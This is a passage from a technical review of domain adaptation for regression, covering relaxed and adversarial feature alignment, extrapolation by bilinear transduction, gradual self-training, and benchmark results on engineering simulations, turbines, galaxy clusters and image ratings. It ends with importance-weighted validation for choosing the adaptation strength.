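The equation also separates target features that occur in the source from those that never do. $m_S$ has no definite value for features that never occur in the source, just as Chen and Xia found for inputs outside the source support. The regressor therefore has to extrapolate if the encoder keeps the domains apart. Merging the domains avoids this extrapolation but assumes a correspondence between source and target inputs.

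### Relaxed alignment

If coverage is enough, the encoder only has to place target features where there are also source features. Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, turned this idea into a training objective. Their distance between domains is zero whenever

$$\frac{p_T(z)}{p_S(z)}\le1+\beta\quad\text{for every }z$$

Setting $\beta=0$ requires exact alignment, and larger values allow the target to concentrate in part of the source distribution. In one version, each training step uses the domain classifier to rank the source features by how much they resemble target features. It then keeps only the top $1/(1+\beta)$ of them for the domain loss, which is one fifth for $\beta=4$.

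They tested this version on two collections of handwritten digits. The source contained all ten digits in equal numbers. The table gives the target accuracy in per cent.

| Digits in the target | No adaptation | DANN | Relaxed, β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 74.3 | 50.0 | 81.0 |
| 5 to 9 | 59.5 | 28.2 | 60.8 |
| 0 to 9 | 66.7 | 78.5 | 82.0 |

Relaxation avoids most of the damage that DANN does when digits are missing, although for digits 5 to 9 it hardly improves on no adaptation. *Adversarial Support Alignment* (Tong, Garipov and colleagues, 2022) goes further by aligning only the supports and ignoring densities. It was more robust to label shift than other alignment methods.

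If the regressor fits the source exactly, placing target features within the source support restricts target predictions to the range of the source outputs, a limit that these tests do not show. In the $x^2$ example, no target prediction can exceed 1, while the true values go up to 4. With $\beta=4$, the lowest possible target error is 2.90. Even with no limit on $\beta$, it is 2.53, almost twice the straight line's error.

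Relaxation does not identify the correct pairing either. Wu, Kaushik and colleagues say that how to guarantee training finds the right alignment is an open question, but they prove that it does under certain conditions. Every connected cluster of the target must have one label and overlap the source. The encoder must be continuous, keep the source classes a fixed distance apart, and satisfy the density condition. A continuous function cannot split a connected cluster between two separated regions, so the part that overlaps the source determines the label of the rest. For example, medium-sized cats and dogs in the source could link small animals to large ones.

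This proof does not cover completely separate domains, as the paper acknowledges. It also relies on a gap between classes, which a continuous output usually lacks. A connected target cluster could therefore shift along the source features from low outputs to high ones without crossing a gap.

### Adversarial training across a large gap

When the supports of the source and target features don't overlap, the domain classifier gives the encoder little guidance towards any alignment, even a wrong one. Suppose the source features are uniform between 0 and 1, and the target features are uniform between $k$ and $k+1$. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between them is $k\ln2$ for $k$ up to 1, and $\ln2$ for every larger $k$. Moving the target from $k=10$ to $k=2$ leaves the divergence unchanged, so an encoder trained against an optimal classifier gets no training signal to bring the domains closer while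 they remain separate.

Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, studied the consequences for image generation, where a generator makes images and a discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real ones. They proved that if two distributions have bounded, separate supports, there is always a smooth discriminator that classifies every example correctly and has zero gradient wherever there are data. As the trained discriminator approaches this one, the generator's gradient shrinks to zero.

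They then froze a generator at several stages of training and trained a new discriminator against it each time. The discriminator's accuracy reached 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 steps. Within 4,000 steps, the generator's gradient shrank by as much as five orders of magnitude.

Arjovsky and Bottou found that the usual remedy, a generator loss that does not flatten out, makes the gradient unstable. If the errors in the discriminator's output and in its slope are independent random noise, the generator's updates have infinite variance. They considered this assumption too strong, so they also measured the gradients, which grew larger and noisier as the discriminator improved.

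The proof that a perfect, flat classifier exists also applies to DANN's features. The claim that DANN's gradient vanishes in practice is an inference from image generation, but it is well founded because gradient reversal corresponds to the original loss, which flattens out. The inference is weaker for the unstable gradients, because standard DANN does not use the alternative loss. DANN also differs from image generation in that its encoder moves both distributions and its classifier rarely trains to completion between encoder updates.

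A vanished gradient may do little harm, because the model stays close to the unadapted one. In the $x^2$ example this would be better than successful alignment, since a straight line has an error of 1.34 and the aligned model has an error of at least 4.33.

A large $\lambda$ can instead lead the encoder to discard information it needs, in the extreme case by giving every input the same feature. With an optimal domain classifier, this constant encoder has an objective of $\mathrm{Var}(y)-\lambda\ln2$, where $\mathrm{Var}(y)$ is the variance of the source outputs. An encoder that keeps the domains fully separate and fits the source perfectly has an objective of 0. The constant encoder is therefore preferable to it when

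$$\lambda>\frac{\mathrm{Var}(y)}{\ln2}$$

The threshold is 1.44 for outputs scaled to unit variance, and 0.13 in the unscaled $x^2$ example. This calculation shows which solutions the objective favours, but doesn't predict which one training will find. A flexible encoder can also achieve an even better objective value with an alignment that is informative but wrong. Kharuk observed this kind of collapse in regression, but label shift caused it rather than a gap between the supports.

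Arjovsky and Bottou suggest adding noise to the discriminator's inputs to make the distributions overlap. They also propose the Wasserstein distance, which falls as the distributions approach each other even when they don't overlap. Both ideas could give the encoder a useful gradient, but neither would determine which target points correspond to which source points. In the $x^2$ example, shifting moves every target input by 1 and reflecting moves them by 1 on average, so the average transport distance is the same for both.

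### Extrapolation through differences

Predicting outside the source support requires an assumption about how the function continues. Fitting a straight line or correcting a physical formula makes such an assumption directly. Bilinear transduction, which *Learning to Extrapolate* (2023) introduced, makes a more flexible one. It predicts the output for $x$ from a labelled training input $a$, called the anchor, and the difference $\Delta=x-a$:

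$$h(x)=f(\Delta)\cdot g(a)$$

Here $f$ and $g$ are networks that return vectors, and the dot is their inner product. Training uses pairs of labelled points. For $y=x^2$, vectors of length three are enough:

$$(a+\Delta)^2=(1,\,2\Delta,\,\Delta^2)\cdot(a^2,\,a,\,1)$$

To predict the output at $x=1.7$, the method could use the anchor 0.8 and the difference 0.9. The source doesn't include the input 1.7, so it has no pair that combines this anchor and difference, but it does contain inputs near 0.8 and pairs of inputs 0.9 apart. The inner product of $(1,1.8,0.81)$ and $(0.64,0.8,1)$ is 2.89, which is the correct answer. In a table with a row for each anchor and a column for each difference, the short vectors make it possible to fill in missing entries like this one.

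The method needs this simple structure to hold. According to *Compositional Conservatism* (2024), it also needs training data that cover the components of the test points. In the example, no two source inputs are more than 1 apart, so the method cannot extrapolate beyond $x=2$. It also becomes less reliable near that limit, because only anchors between 0 and 0.1 provide training pairs with a difference of 0.9.

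In *Known Unknowns*, Segal, Netanyahu and colleagues (2025) applied the method to materials and molecules. For each property, they withheld the 5% of samples with the highest values and trained on pairs in which the anchor had the lower value. To predict a property of a new material, the method selects an anchor that differs from the new material in much the same way as two training materials differ from each other. For the stiffness of B₄ReU, for example, it used BiHoPd as the anchor because the training data included a similar pair, BiDyPd and B₄ReTh.

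The table compares the mean absolute errors with those of CrabNet, a neural network that predicts properties from chemical composition. "Above" refers to the withheld top 5%, and "within" to a random sample of the remaining materials.

| Property | Samples | CrabNet, above | Transduction, above | CrabNet, within | Transduction, within |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk modulus (GPa) | 6,307 | 57.8 | 45.8 | 10.2 | 19.4 |
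| Shear modulus (GPa) | 6,184 | 65.3 | 63.2 | 8.8 | 13.6 |
| Measured bandgap (eV) | 2,154 | 2.70 | 2.54 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| Yield strength of steel (MPa) | 312 | 740 | 591 | 52 | 156 |

Above the training range, transduction had the lowest error of the four methods tested in 10 of 12 tasks on solids, though some of its margins were smaller than the standard errors. Within the range, CrabNet was more accurate than transduction in all 12. Transduction therefore reduces the loss of accuracy from extrapolating, but much of the loss remains.

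It was more useful for finding exceptional candidates. For the 6,307 bulk moduli, it identified 50% of the withheld materials as exceeding the training range, compared with 31% for CrabNet. For the steels, the smallest dataset, no method identified any, but the withheld 5% was only about 16 steels.

These tests withheld extreme outputs rather than a region of inputs, so they do not show how well the method handles a new geometry or parameter range. Segal and colleagues caution that the method's theoretical guarantees may not fully apply to their setting. They did not compare the method with domain-adversarial training. Unlike DANN, transduction needs no target inputs during training, so it is also an option for domain generalisation.

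### Adapting in small steps

If unlabelled inputs are available between source and target, a model can adapt gradually. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, studied a method that first trains a classifier on the labelled source data. This classifier labels the inputs of the nearest intermediate domain, and a new classifier is trained on those labels. The method repeats these two steps on each successive domain until it reaches the target.

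One experiment used digits rotated by 0 to 5 degrees as the source and digits rotated by 55 to 60 degrees as the target. In another, the task was to classify school portraits by gender, with photographs from 1905 to 1935 as the source and from 1969 to 1973 as the target. The table gives target accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Rotated digits | Portraits |
|---|---|---|
| Source only | 31.9 | 75.3 |
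| Self-training on the target | 33.0 | 76.9 |
| Self-training on all unlabelled images at once | 38.0 | 78.9 |
| Gradual self-training | 87.9 | 83.8 |

The order of the domains matters, since pooling the same images gave much less improvement. The individual inputs also have to change gradually. When Kumar and colleagues built the intermediate domains by mixing nearly upright digits with a growing share of fully rotated ones, accuracy was only 33.5%. Errors can also accumulate. Kumar and colleagues' upper bound on the loss at least doubles with each step, and they constructed cases in which the loss itself grows exponentially.

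This procedure does not carry over directly to regression. *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022) writes the update for a general loss $\ell$ as

$$h_t=\arg\min_f\sum_{x\in S_t}\ell\left(f(x),h_{t-1}(x)\right)$$

where $S_t$ contains the unlabelled inputs of domain $t$. With squared error, the previous model $h_{t-1}$ already has a loss of zero on its own predictions, so there is no reason to change it. The straight line in the $x^2$ example would still have an error of 1.34 after any number of steps. Classifiers avoid this by rounding their predictions to definite labels. When Kumar and colleagues used unrounded probabilities instead, accuracy on rotated digits fell from 83.8% to 44.1%. A continuous output has no natural equivalent of this rounding.

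Aligning the features in small steps does not solve the problem either. Suppose the source interval moves to the target in ten steps of 0.1, and each step aligns the new interval with the previous one by shifting it back. The ten shifts add up to 1, so the final prediction is $(x-1)^2$ and the error is again 4.33.

Engineers can sometimes create the intermediate domains themselves. Dardeno, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer learning via interpolating structures*, transferred classifiers between simulated bridges of different designs, and between simple physical models of a bridge and an aeroplane. They linked the structures through computer models whose geometry or materials changed step by step. This gave better predictions than direct transfer in some cases. They recommend keeping the path short, measured by the sum of the Wasserstein distances between neighbouring domains:

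$$L_{\text{path}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}W_p(\mu_{t-1},\mu_t)$$

where $\mu_0$ is the source distribution and $\mu_T$ the target. The sum can never be less than the direct distance $W_p(\mu_0,\mu_T)$, so a detour adds to the total shift.

Intermediate domains help regression most when they are labelled, and a simulator can often provide the labels. In the $x^2$ example, a straight line fitted to labelled inputs between 0.5 and 1.5 would have a target error of 0.15 instead of 1.34.

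## Tests on new regions of the input domain

Alignment can go wrong when source and target do not overlap, as a simple formula with a few inputs shows. Experiments are needed to measure how often this happens with real networks and data. The SIMSHIFT benchmark of Setinek and colleagues tests this on engineering simulations, with unlabelled inputs from the new parameter range.

### Four industrial simulations

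The simulations cover a metal slab passing between rollers, a punch bending a metal sheet, the rotor of an electric motor at bursting speed, and air flowing past the hot fins of a heatsink. The network predicts whole fields, such as the stress at every point of the slab. Engineers who know each process suggested which parameter should separate source from target.

| Simulation | Parameter that differs | Runs | Easy | Medium | Hard |
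|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot rolling | Reduction in slab thickness | 5,000 | 1.47 | 1.77 | 1.79 |
| Sheet metal forming | Sheet thickness | 4,000 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 1.12 |
| Electric motor | One rotor design parameter | 3,195 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Heatsink | Number of fins | 512 | 0.77 | 1.77 | 2.00 |

The last three columns give the proxy A-distance at three levels of difficulty. The parameter ranges never overlap, so a classifier that received the parameter itself would always reach a distance of 2. These values are lower because the classifier received the simulated output fields instead. A distance of 0.31 means that it misclassified 42% of cases, and 2.00 (1.995 before rounding) means that it misclassified about 1 in 800. High values therefore indicate that the outputs differ between source and target, in which case exact alignment conflicts with accuracy.

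Setinek and colleagues compared DANN, CORAL, DARE-GRAM and central moment discrepancy (CMD). CMD compares the two domains' average features and their central moments, such as variance and skewness, up to the fifth order. The researchers did 1,508 training runs, most at medium difficulty, using several adaptation strengths, several kinds of network and four random seeds.

The networks differ in how they combine information from different parts of the mesh. PointNet gives every mesh point a summary of the whole mesh, GraphSAGE passes information between neighbouring points, and Transolver is a transformer. The heatsink meshes were too large for GraphSAGE, so UPT and GINO, which work with a compressed version of the fields, replaced it.

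Alignment affects only a small part of each model. A separate encoder turns the design parameters into eight numbers, and the alignment loss applies to these alone. The main network receives these numbers and the mesh coordinates, so any geometry visible in the mesh still reaches it even if the eight numbers are perfectly aligned. This protects the predictions from some of the damage alignment can do, but it also limits how similar alignment can make the two domains look.

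### Falling averages

The main measure is the root mean squared error, normalised and averaged over all predicted quantities. In all 13 combinations of network and simulation, the best adapted version of the network had a lower target error than the unadapted one. CORAL was the best method in nine combinations, and DANN and DARE-GRAM were each best in two. Both of DANN's were with PointNet, where it lowered the average target error from 0.305 to 0.237 on hot rolling and from 0.490 to 0.365 on heatsinks. On hot rolling, the target error was still far above the average source error of 0.029.

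These figures are optimistic for anyone without target labels, because Setinek and colleagues used the target error to pick the best of 12 combinations of alignment method and selection rule for each network.

DANN also reduced the average source error, from 0.035 to 0.029 (17%) on hot rolling and from 0.428 to 0.315 (26%) on heatsinks. The target reductions were 22% and 26%. There is no obvious reason why alignment should improve source predictions this much. The extra loss may act as a regulariser, reducing overfitting in both domains. If that were the main effect, a penalty on large weights might achieve the same without any target inputs.

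The errors for the separate quantities contradict this explanation, because they changed much less than the averages did. The table gives percentage changes relative to the unadapted network.

| Simulation, network and method | Average, source | Average, target | Separate target errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling, PointNet, DANN | −17 | −22 | 0 to −20, mean −8 |
| Rolling, GraphSAGE, CORAL | −20 | −24 | −3 to −14, mean −9 |
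| Forming, Transolver, CORAL | −21 | −24 | stresses and strains −5 to −9 |
| Motor, Transolver, CORAL | −25 | −25 | stress and strain −5 |
| Heatsink, PointNet, DANN | −26 | −26 | velocity +2, temperature +9, pressure −28 |

A second DANN result on heatsinks, with a different adaptation strength, is even harder to reconcile. The average target error reportedly fell by 24%, but the velocity error stayed the same and the temperature and pressure errors rose slightly, so the average should not have fallen at all.

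The averages for adapted and unadapted networks do not seem to be comparable. With CORAL, the average source error on heatsinks was about three quarters of its unadapted value for all four networks, although the individual source errors changed by only a few per cent. The ratio may be nearly constant because the two sets of averages cover different numbers of quantities, but the tables do not establish the cause. Recalculating the averages for the unadapted networks would settle this.

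Regularisation can then account for very little, because the source errors barely improved. For PointNet with DANN on hot rolling, the separate source errors fell by less than 4%. The true gain in the target is closer to 8% than to 22%, and it is uncertain. For example, the target stress error fell from 11.3 to 10.1 megapascals, with a standard deviation of 0.9 between seeds in both cases.

### The methods compared on single quantities

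Comparing errors for a single physical quantity avoids the problem with the averages. The table gives the mean target error over four seeds, for stress in megapascals in the first three simulations and for temperature in kelvin in the heatsinks. All the adapted results use the same rule to choose the adaptation strength, and this rule needs no target labels.

| Simulation and network | No adaptation | DANN | CORAL | CMD | DARE-GRAM |
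|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling, GraphSAGE | 9.11 | 20.85 | 8.88 | 14.71 | 10.30 |
| Rolling, PointNet | 11.25 | 10.09 | 19.72 | 23.71 | 10.52 |
| Rolling, Transolver | 29.02 | 26.09 | 23.00 | 29.44 | 39.56 |
| Forming, GraphSAGE | 12.50 | 23.47 | 12.67 | 13.21 | 12.93 |
| Forming, PointNet | 11.78 | 11.40 | 11.02 | 11.12 | 11.33 |
| Forming, Transolver | 3.45 | 3.37 | 3.21 | 3.49 | 3.32 |
| Motor, GraphSAGE | 13.86 | 21.05 | 14.02 | 17.93 | 14.01 |
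| Motor, PointNet | 12.11 | 21.84 | 12.41 | 16.34 | 12.39 |
| Motor, Transolver | 2.50 | 3.38 | 2.39 | 2.76 | 2.59 |
| Heatsink, PointNet | 12.93 | 13.05 | 12.90 | 12.82 | 16.79 |
| Heatsink, Transolver | 14.14 | 15.04 | 14.10 | 14.43 | 13.92 |
| Heatsink, UPT | 14.42 | 15.43 | 14.64 | 14.79 | 14.49 |
| Heatsink, GINO | 14.73 | 18.09 | 15.07 | 14.41 | 14.85 |

These results are much less favourable. DANN had a lower error than no adaptation in only 4 of the 13 rows, CORAL in 7, DARE-GRAM in 4 and CMD in 3. Many of these improvements are smaller than the variation between seeds. The large errors are often due to a few failed runs. For instance, DANN's mean error of 20.85 in the first row has a standard deviation of 22.05.

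On the motor, however, DANN consistently raised the stress error, by 35% to 80%, and with PointNet all four seeds gave similarly poor results. This was largely because the adaptation strength was poorly chosen. Choosing it with target labels reduced PointNet's error to 12.04, about the same as without adaptation.

The motor also had the smallest shift, so adaptation had little to correct. The unadapted Transolver was about as accurate in the target as in the source, with average errors of 0.057 and 0.059. On sheet metal forming, its errors were 0.072 and 0.067. A parameter range absent from the labelled data is not necessarily difficult, and a good network may handle it without adaptation.

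The choice of network mattered more than alignment. On hot rolling, GraphSAGE and Transolver without adaptation had nearly equal source errors (0.025 and 0.027) but target errors of 0.262 and 0.940. No alignment method came close to removing this difference. On heatsinks, PointNet had the highest source error of the four networks and the lowest target error. Validation on source data would not have predicted either result.

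Setinek and colleagues also report measures that engineers use in practice, and some of these got worse with adaptation. For temperature, the most important output for heatsinks, the version of PointNet with DANN that had the lowest average error was less accurate than the unadapted network, with an error of 14.2 kelvin instead of 12.9. Its relative error along a line through the heatsink was also higher.

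The deterioration in sheet metal forming is less certain. The relative stress error along the centre of the sheet rose from 0.03 to 0.13 for the best Transolver and from 0.17 to 0.71 for the best GraphSAGE, while the stress error over the whole sheet hardly changed. GraphSAGE's error along the centre was near 0.7 with every alignment method, even when target labels were used to choose the adaptation strength. Because these values are so similar, a difference in how the error was calculated is as plausible as a real loss of accuracy.

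### One turbine in two seasons

DANN has performed better when the machine stays the same and only its surroundings change. In *DANNTe*, Strazzera, Gori and Veneri (2022) built a virtual sensor for a prototype gas turbine. A virtual sensor is a model that estimates one sensor's reading from others, which is useful when the physical sensor is missing. The data came from 30 sensors, with labelled source data from December to February and unlabelled target data from June and July.

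DANNTe adapts DANN to time series. Its encoder is a recurrent network, which processes measurements in sequence and carries information from one to the next. Shuffling would destroy this sequence, so each batch keeps the measurements in their original order, half from the source season and half from the target season. A mask excludes the target half from the regression loss, so the regression and domain losses can both be computed from one forward pass.

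The table gives mean squared errors, with the output scaled to unit variance. The last column is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the source and target features, which is 0 for identical distributions.

| Model | Winter error | Summer error | Feature divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter average for every input | 0.999 | 0.775 | n/a |
| No adaptation | 0.007 | 0.051 | 0.61 |
| DANN | 0.008 | 0.036 | 0.27 |
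| DANNTe | 0.008 | 0.023 | 0.25 |
| Labels from both seasons | 0.009 | 0.018 | 0.12 |

DANN closed 45% of the gap between the unadapted network and the network trained with summer labels, and DANNTe closed 85%. The remaining 15% is smaller than the variation between cross-validation folds.

Winter and summer features were most similar in the network trained with labels from both seasons, although it had no alignment loss. A good model for this problem evidently does not need to distinguish the seasons very clearly, so alignment makes the encoder more like that of a good model. In Kharuk's air-shower simulations, by contrast, the features were still easy to separate by domain after successful adaptation.

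DANNTe's error was 36% lower than DANN's, but its feature divergence was almost the same (0.25 compared with 0.27), so better alignment does not explain the improvement. Strazzera and colleagues attribute it to how DANNTe handles time, which is plausible.

The shift from winter to summer was mild, which made the test easier than it might appear. Without adaptation, the network's summer error was only 7% of the error from always predicting the winter average. Strazzera and colleagues found that $\lambda=1.5$ worked best but didn't describe how they chose it. If they used the summer labels they had for evaluation, a user without such labels should expect a smaller gain. The researchers planned to transfer the model from the prototype to customers' turbines, which would be a harder test because operating conditions would change too.

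### Matching features with biased predictions

Estimating the masses of galaxy clusters is a test in which the relation between input and output also changes. Astronomers cannot observe these masses directly, so they train networks on simulated clusters and apply them to real ones. In *The Importance of Being Adaptable*, Ntampaka, Ćiprijanović and colleagues (2025) imitated the move from simulated to real clusters with two simulations that treat the physics of gas differently. The source had 1,148 clusters, 1,041 of them for training, and the target had 329, most observed from three directions. The inputs were the gas's temperature, total mass and distribution from the centre outwards.

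Their method aligns the two simulations with an autoencoder instead of adversarial training. The encoder compresses each cluster's inputs into three numbers, from which a regressor predicts the mass and a decoder reconstructs the original inputs. The regressor learns from source clusters only, but the decoder learns from both simulations, so the encoder must represent both with the same three numbers. Unlike DANN, reconstruction trains the encoder to preserve information about the target.

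The table compares it with a plain network and with a network trained on 4,200 copies of the source clusters. The copies have randomly changed temperatures and gas masses, to cover a range of possible physics. The last row is for a standard formula, a power law in the product of gas mass and temperature. Scatter is the spread of the errors, and bias is the median error.

| Model | Source scatter | Target scatter | Target bias |
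|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 6.1% | 7.5% | 4.5% too low |
| Network with altered copies | 7.8% | 8.4% | 4.5% too low |
| Network with shared features | 7.7% | 7.6% | 7% too low |
| Power law fitted to each simulation | 7.4% | 5.4% | none |

After training, source and target features occupied almost the same regions in a two-dimensional plot. But predictions on the target domain had no less scatter than the plain network's, and slightly more bias. The plot is weak evidence of alignment, because a classifier might still have separated the two sets of features. The result still fits the theory for conditional shift, which applies here because the two simulations follow different relations between gas and total mass.

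The comparison with the power law is not entirely fair, because Ntampaka and colleagues fitted the formula's two parameters to the true masses in the target simulation, while the networks received no target masses. (In practice, astronomers calibrate such formulas with masses measured from the bending of light.) When Ntampaka and colleagues fitted the formula to the source simulation and applied it to the target, it was biased too. The study is therefore better evidence that a few target labels help than that neural networks have a particular weakness. As the paper acknowledges, a similar calibration could remove the networks' bias.

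The one advantage of the network with shared features was that its scatter was nearly the same in both simulations. Its source validation error was therefore a realistic estimate of its target scatter, whereas the plain network's was too low. The source validation error still did not indicate the size of the target bias, which was much larger than the source bias.

### From one kind of image to another

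Hayashi and colleagues tested a larger change with image ratings, from one subject, such as art, to another, such as landscapes. Labels were scarce, because the final stage of training used only 100 of each person's ratings. DANN improved results on average, but its effect varied widely across the six directions. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual ratings.

| Source and target | No adaptation | DANN | DARE-GRAM | Trained on target |
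|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art to fashion | 0.081 | 0.116 | 0.219 | 0.366 |
| Art to landscapes | 0.162 | 0.164 | 0.361 | 0.504 |
| Fashion to art | 0.154 | 0.228 | 0.332 | 0.539 |
| Fashion to landscapes | 0.086 | 0.164 | 0.225 | 0.504 |
| Landscapes to art | 0.254 | 0.307 | 0.318 | 0.539 |
| Landscapes to fashion | 0.131 | 0.184 | 0.225 | 0.366 |

DANN never did worse than no adaptation, but its gain ranged from 0.002 to 0.078 and had no simple relation to how badly the unadapted model did. Other adversarial methods were less reliable. For example, ALDA, which uses the domain classifier to correct the model's predictions of target labels, averaged 0.077, about half the unadapted value of 0.145.

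Hayashi and colleagues used no target ratings for tuning, so their results are closer to what a user could achieve than results tuned with target labels. They also checked whether age, personality or rating habits predicted who benefited from DARE-GRAM. None had a clear effect in more than one of the six directions. The benefit probably depends on how much of a person's taste carries over from one subject to the other, which is hard to know without target ratings.

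Hayashi and colleagues plotted the features of art and landscapes for two people. After adaptation with RSD or DARE-GRAM, the two sets of features still overlapped only partly, but partial alignment was enough for a large improvement in ranking.

### Regions absent from training

All the alignment methods in these tests had access to target inputs. In the galaxy study, these were even the same inputs on which the final evaluation took place. If no target inputs exist, standard DANN has nothing to compare the source with. It can still run if the labelled data come from several domains, such as different machines. The domain classifier then has to identify which of $K$ source domains an input came from, and its loss is

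$$L_d=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln c_{k_i}(z_i)$$

where $k_i$ is the domain of input $i$ and $c_{k_i}(z_i)$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to it. With equally many inputs from each domain, perfect alignment raises the best possible loss to $\ln K$, which is 1.39 for four machines.

Domain-adversarial training should generalise if features that do not vary between the known domains also do not vary in a new one. This is a reasonable expectation if the domains differ only in ways that do not affect the target. Suppose each machine has two sensors for the same temperature, and one has an offset that varies from machine to machine. Alignment encourages the encoder to ignore that sensor. If it does, a different offset on a new machine will not affect the predictions.

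A new range of a design parameter is a different case, because aligning the sources can hinder extrapolation. Suppose that $y=x$, with one source covering inputs from 0 to 1, another from 1 to 2, and an unseen target from 2 to 3. A straight line fitted to both sources predicts the target perfectly. But the average outputs of the two sources are 0.5 and 1.5, so by the Wasserstein inequality, exact alignment would force their mean absolute errors to add up to at least 1. To make the sources indistinguishable, the encoder has to discard information about $x$ that the model needs to extrapolate.

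Unlike in unsupervised adaptation, every domain aligned in this version has labels, so if alignment removes information needed to predict the output, the source error rises and a validation set can reveal it. Ordinary validation still doesn't measure error outside the known ranges. Holding out each source domain in turn gives a better estimate of that error, at least for new domains that differ from the known ones about as much as the known ones differ from each other.

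The best-known regression test of this kind is in WILDS, a collection of datasets with real distribution shifts that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues published in 2021. The task is to predict household wealth from satellite images of African countries that are absent from the training data. Methods meant to improve generalisation, including CORAL applied between the training countries, did no better than ordinary training. A later extension of WILDS added unlabelled images, including some from the test countries, which makes the task one of domain adaptation. On this version, DANN still did worse than ordinary training.

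DANN itself has been tested more on image classification. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared it with many other methods on domains absent from training. When all methods were tuned equally carefully, none did substantially better than ordinary training on the pooled source data.

None of these tests combines DANN, a continuous output and a region with no training inputs, so the evidence against DANN in that setting is indirect. SIMSHIFT would allow a direct test, because users can define their own parameter ranges. Researchers could train a network on labelled data from one range and unlabelled inputs from the next, then test it on a third range beyond both.

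Training on more varied labelled data has a better record. Labels from more gas turbines helped Shahabadi Farahani and colleagues make predictions for an unseen turbine, even without adaptation, and additional sources helped Zhang and colleagues predict extreme carrier mobilities. Artificial variety is less dependable. The network trained with altered copies of galaxy clusters, which used no target inputs, did no better than the plain network.

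The table compares the main tests. Except in the last row, target inputs were available in training.

| Test | Shift | Effect of alignment | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot rolling, PointNet with DANN | New range of thickness reduction; output distance 1.77 | Separate target errors 8% lower on average | Target errors 5 to 15 times source errors |
| Heatsink, PointNet with DANN | New range of fin numbers; output distance 1.77 | Pressure error 28% lower, temperature error 9% higher | Pressure error 5 times the source error |
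| Motor, Transolver with CORAL | New range of a rotor parameter; output distance 0.31 | Stress error 5% lower; DANN raised it | Almost none, even without adaptation |
| Turbine sensor, DANN and DANNTe | Same machine, winter to summer | Error 29% lower with DANN, 55% lower with DANNTe | DANNTe's error 28% above full supervision |
| Galaxy clusters, shared features (not adversarial) | Another simulation with different gas physics | No improvement in scatter or bias | Masses 7% too low |
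| Image ratings, DANN | Another kind of image | Rank correlation up from 0.145 to 0.194 | 0.470 with target ratings |
| Wealth from satellite images, CORAL | Countries absent from training | No better than ordinary training | Lower accuracy than in the training countries |

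## Choosing the adaptation strength without target labels

The same alignment method can help or harm depending on the adaptation strength $\lambda$. Setinek and colleagues trained PointNet with DANN on the hot-rolling simulations at several strengths. Choosing the strength with target labels gave an average target error of 0.224, while one rule that uses no target labels led to an error of 1.448.

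If $\lambda$ is very small, the reversed gradient hardly changes the encoder, and the predictions stay close to those without adaptation. At moderate values, the reversed gradient can remove features that do not carry over to the target. At large values, it outweighs the regression loss, and the encoder discards information that the regressor needs.

The useful range of $\lambda$ depends on the shift. In Kharuk's simulated air showers, DANN worked with $\lambda$ between 0.005 and 0.05 when only the pulse shape differed, and between 0.04 and 0.09 when only the physics differed. When both differed, the range was 0.005 to 0.02, which does not overlap the range for physics alone. A value that works for one shift may therefore fail for another, even with the same network and output scale. The ranges can also be narrow, so a search over 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 would have missed the range for the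 physics shift.

Ordinary validation cannot find this range because it measures only the source error. In the hot-rolling example, the two models had source errors of 0.029 and 0.030, but their target errors differed by a factor of more than six. Source validation detects a bad $\lambda$ only when it also raises the source error.

### The domain loss is a poor guide

Raising $\lambda$ until the domain classifier can only guess is an unreliable way to choose it. In Kharuk's test with a physics shift, the domain loss settled at $\ln 2$, the value for guessing between two domains, whether or not adaptation had worked. A classifier that is too weak, or an encoder that gives every input the same features, produces the same loss as successful alignment.

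A new classifier trained on the finished features is no more reliable. In the same test, it separated the domains more accurately after successful adaptation (94%) than before (83%), so selecting the model with the smaller proxy A-distance would have favoured the unadapted one. The stopping score in the heat-flux study has the same weakness.

### Importance-weighted validation

Importance-weighted validation estimates the target error from labelled source points that the model did not train on. Each point counts according to how much more common its input is in the target than in the source. Let $\bar\ell(x)$ be a model's average loss at input $x$. Under covariate shift, this average is the same in both domains. Multiplying and dividing by the source density gives

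$$\mathbb{E}_T[\ell]=\int p_T(x)\,\bar\ell(x)\,dx=\int p_S(x)\,\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}\,\bar\ell(x)\,dx=\mathbb{E}_S\left[\beta(x)\,\ell\right]$$

The weight $\beta(x)=p_T(x)/p_S(x)$ is the one used in reweighting, and the same condition applies: the target support must lie inside the source support.

Suppose there are only three possible inputs, and two models to choose from.

| Input | Source probability | Target probability | Weight | Loss of model A | Loss of model B |
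|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Model A has a lower source error than model B, 0.27 compared with 0.32. With the weights, the errors are 0.48 for A and 0.35 for B, which are exactly their target errors. Weighted validation therefore correctly selects B, while ordinary validation would select A.

Now suppose that input 3 has a source probability of only 0.001, and input 2 has 0.499. The weight of input 3 rises to 500. A validation set of 200 source points has an 82% chance of not containing input 3. If it doesn't, the estimated error of model A is about 0.08. If it contains input 3 once, the estimate is about 2.1. The true error is still 0.48. If input 3 never occurs in the source, its weight is undefined, and the source data contain no information about half of the target.

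The estimate deteriorates quickly as the source and target inputs move apart, even when their supports overlap completely. If both are normally distributed with unit variance and their means are $m$ apart, the average squared weight is $e^{m^2}$. A common rule of thumb divides the number of validation points by this value to get the equivalent number of equally weighted points. 500 points are then equivalent to 184 for $m=1$, nine for $m=2$ and less than one for $m=3$. With several independent inputs, the squared shifts add, so if five inputs each shift by one standard deviation, 500 points are equivalent to about three.

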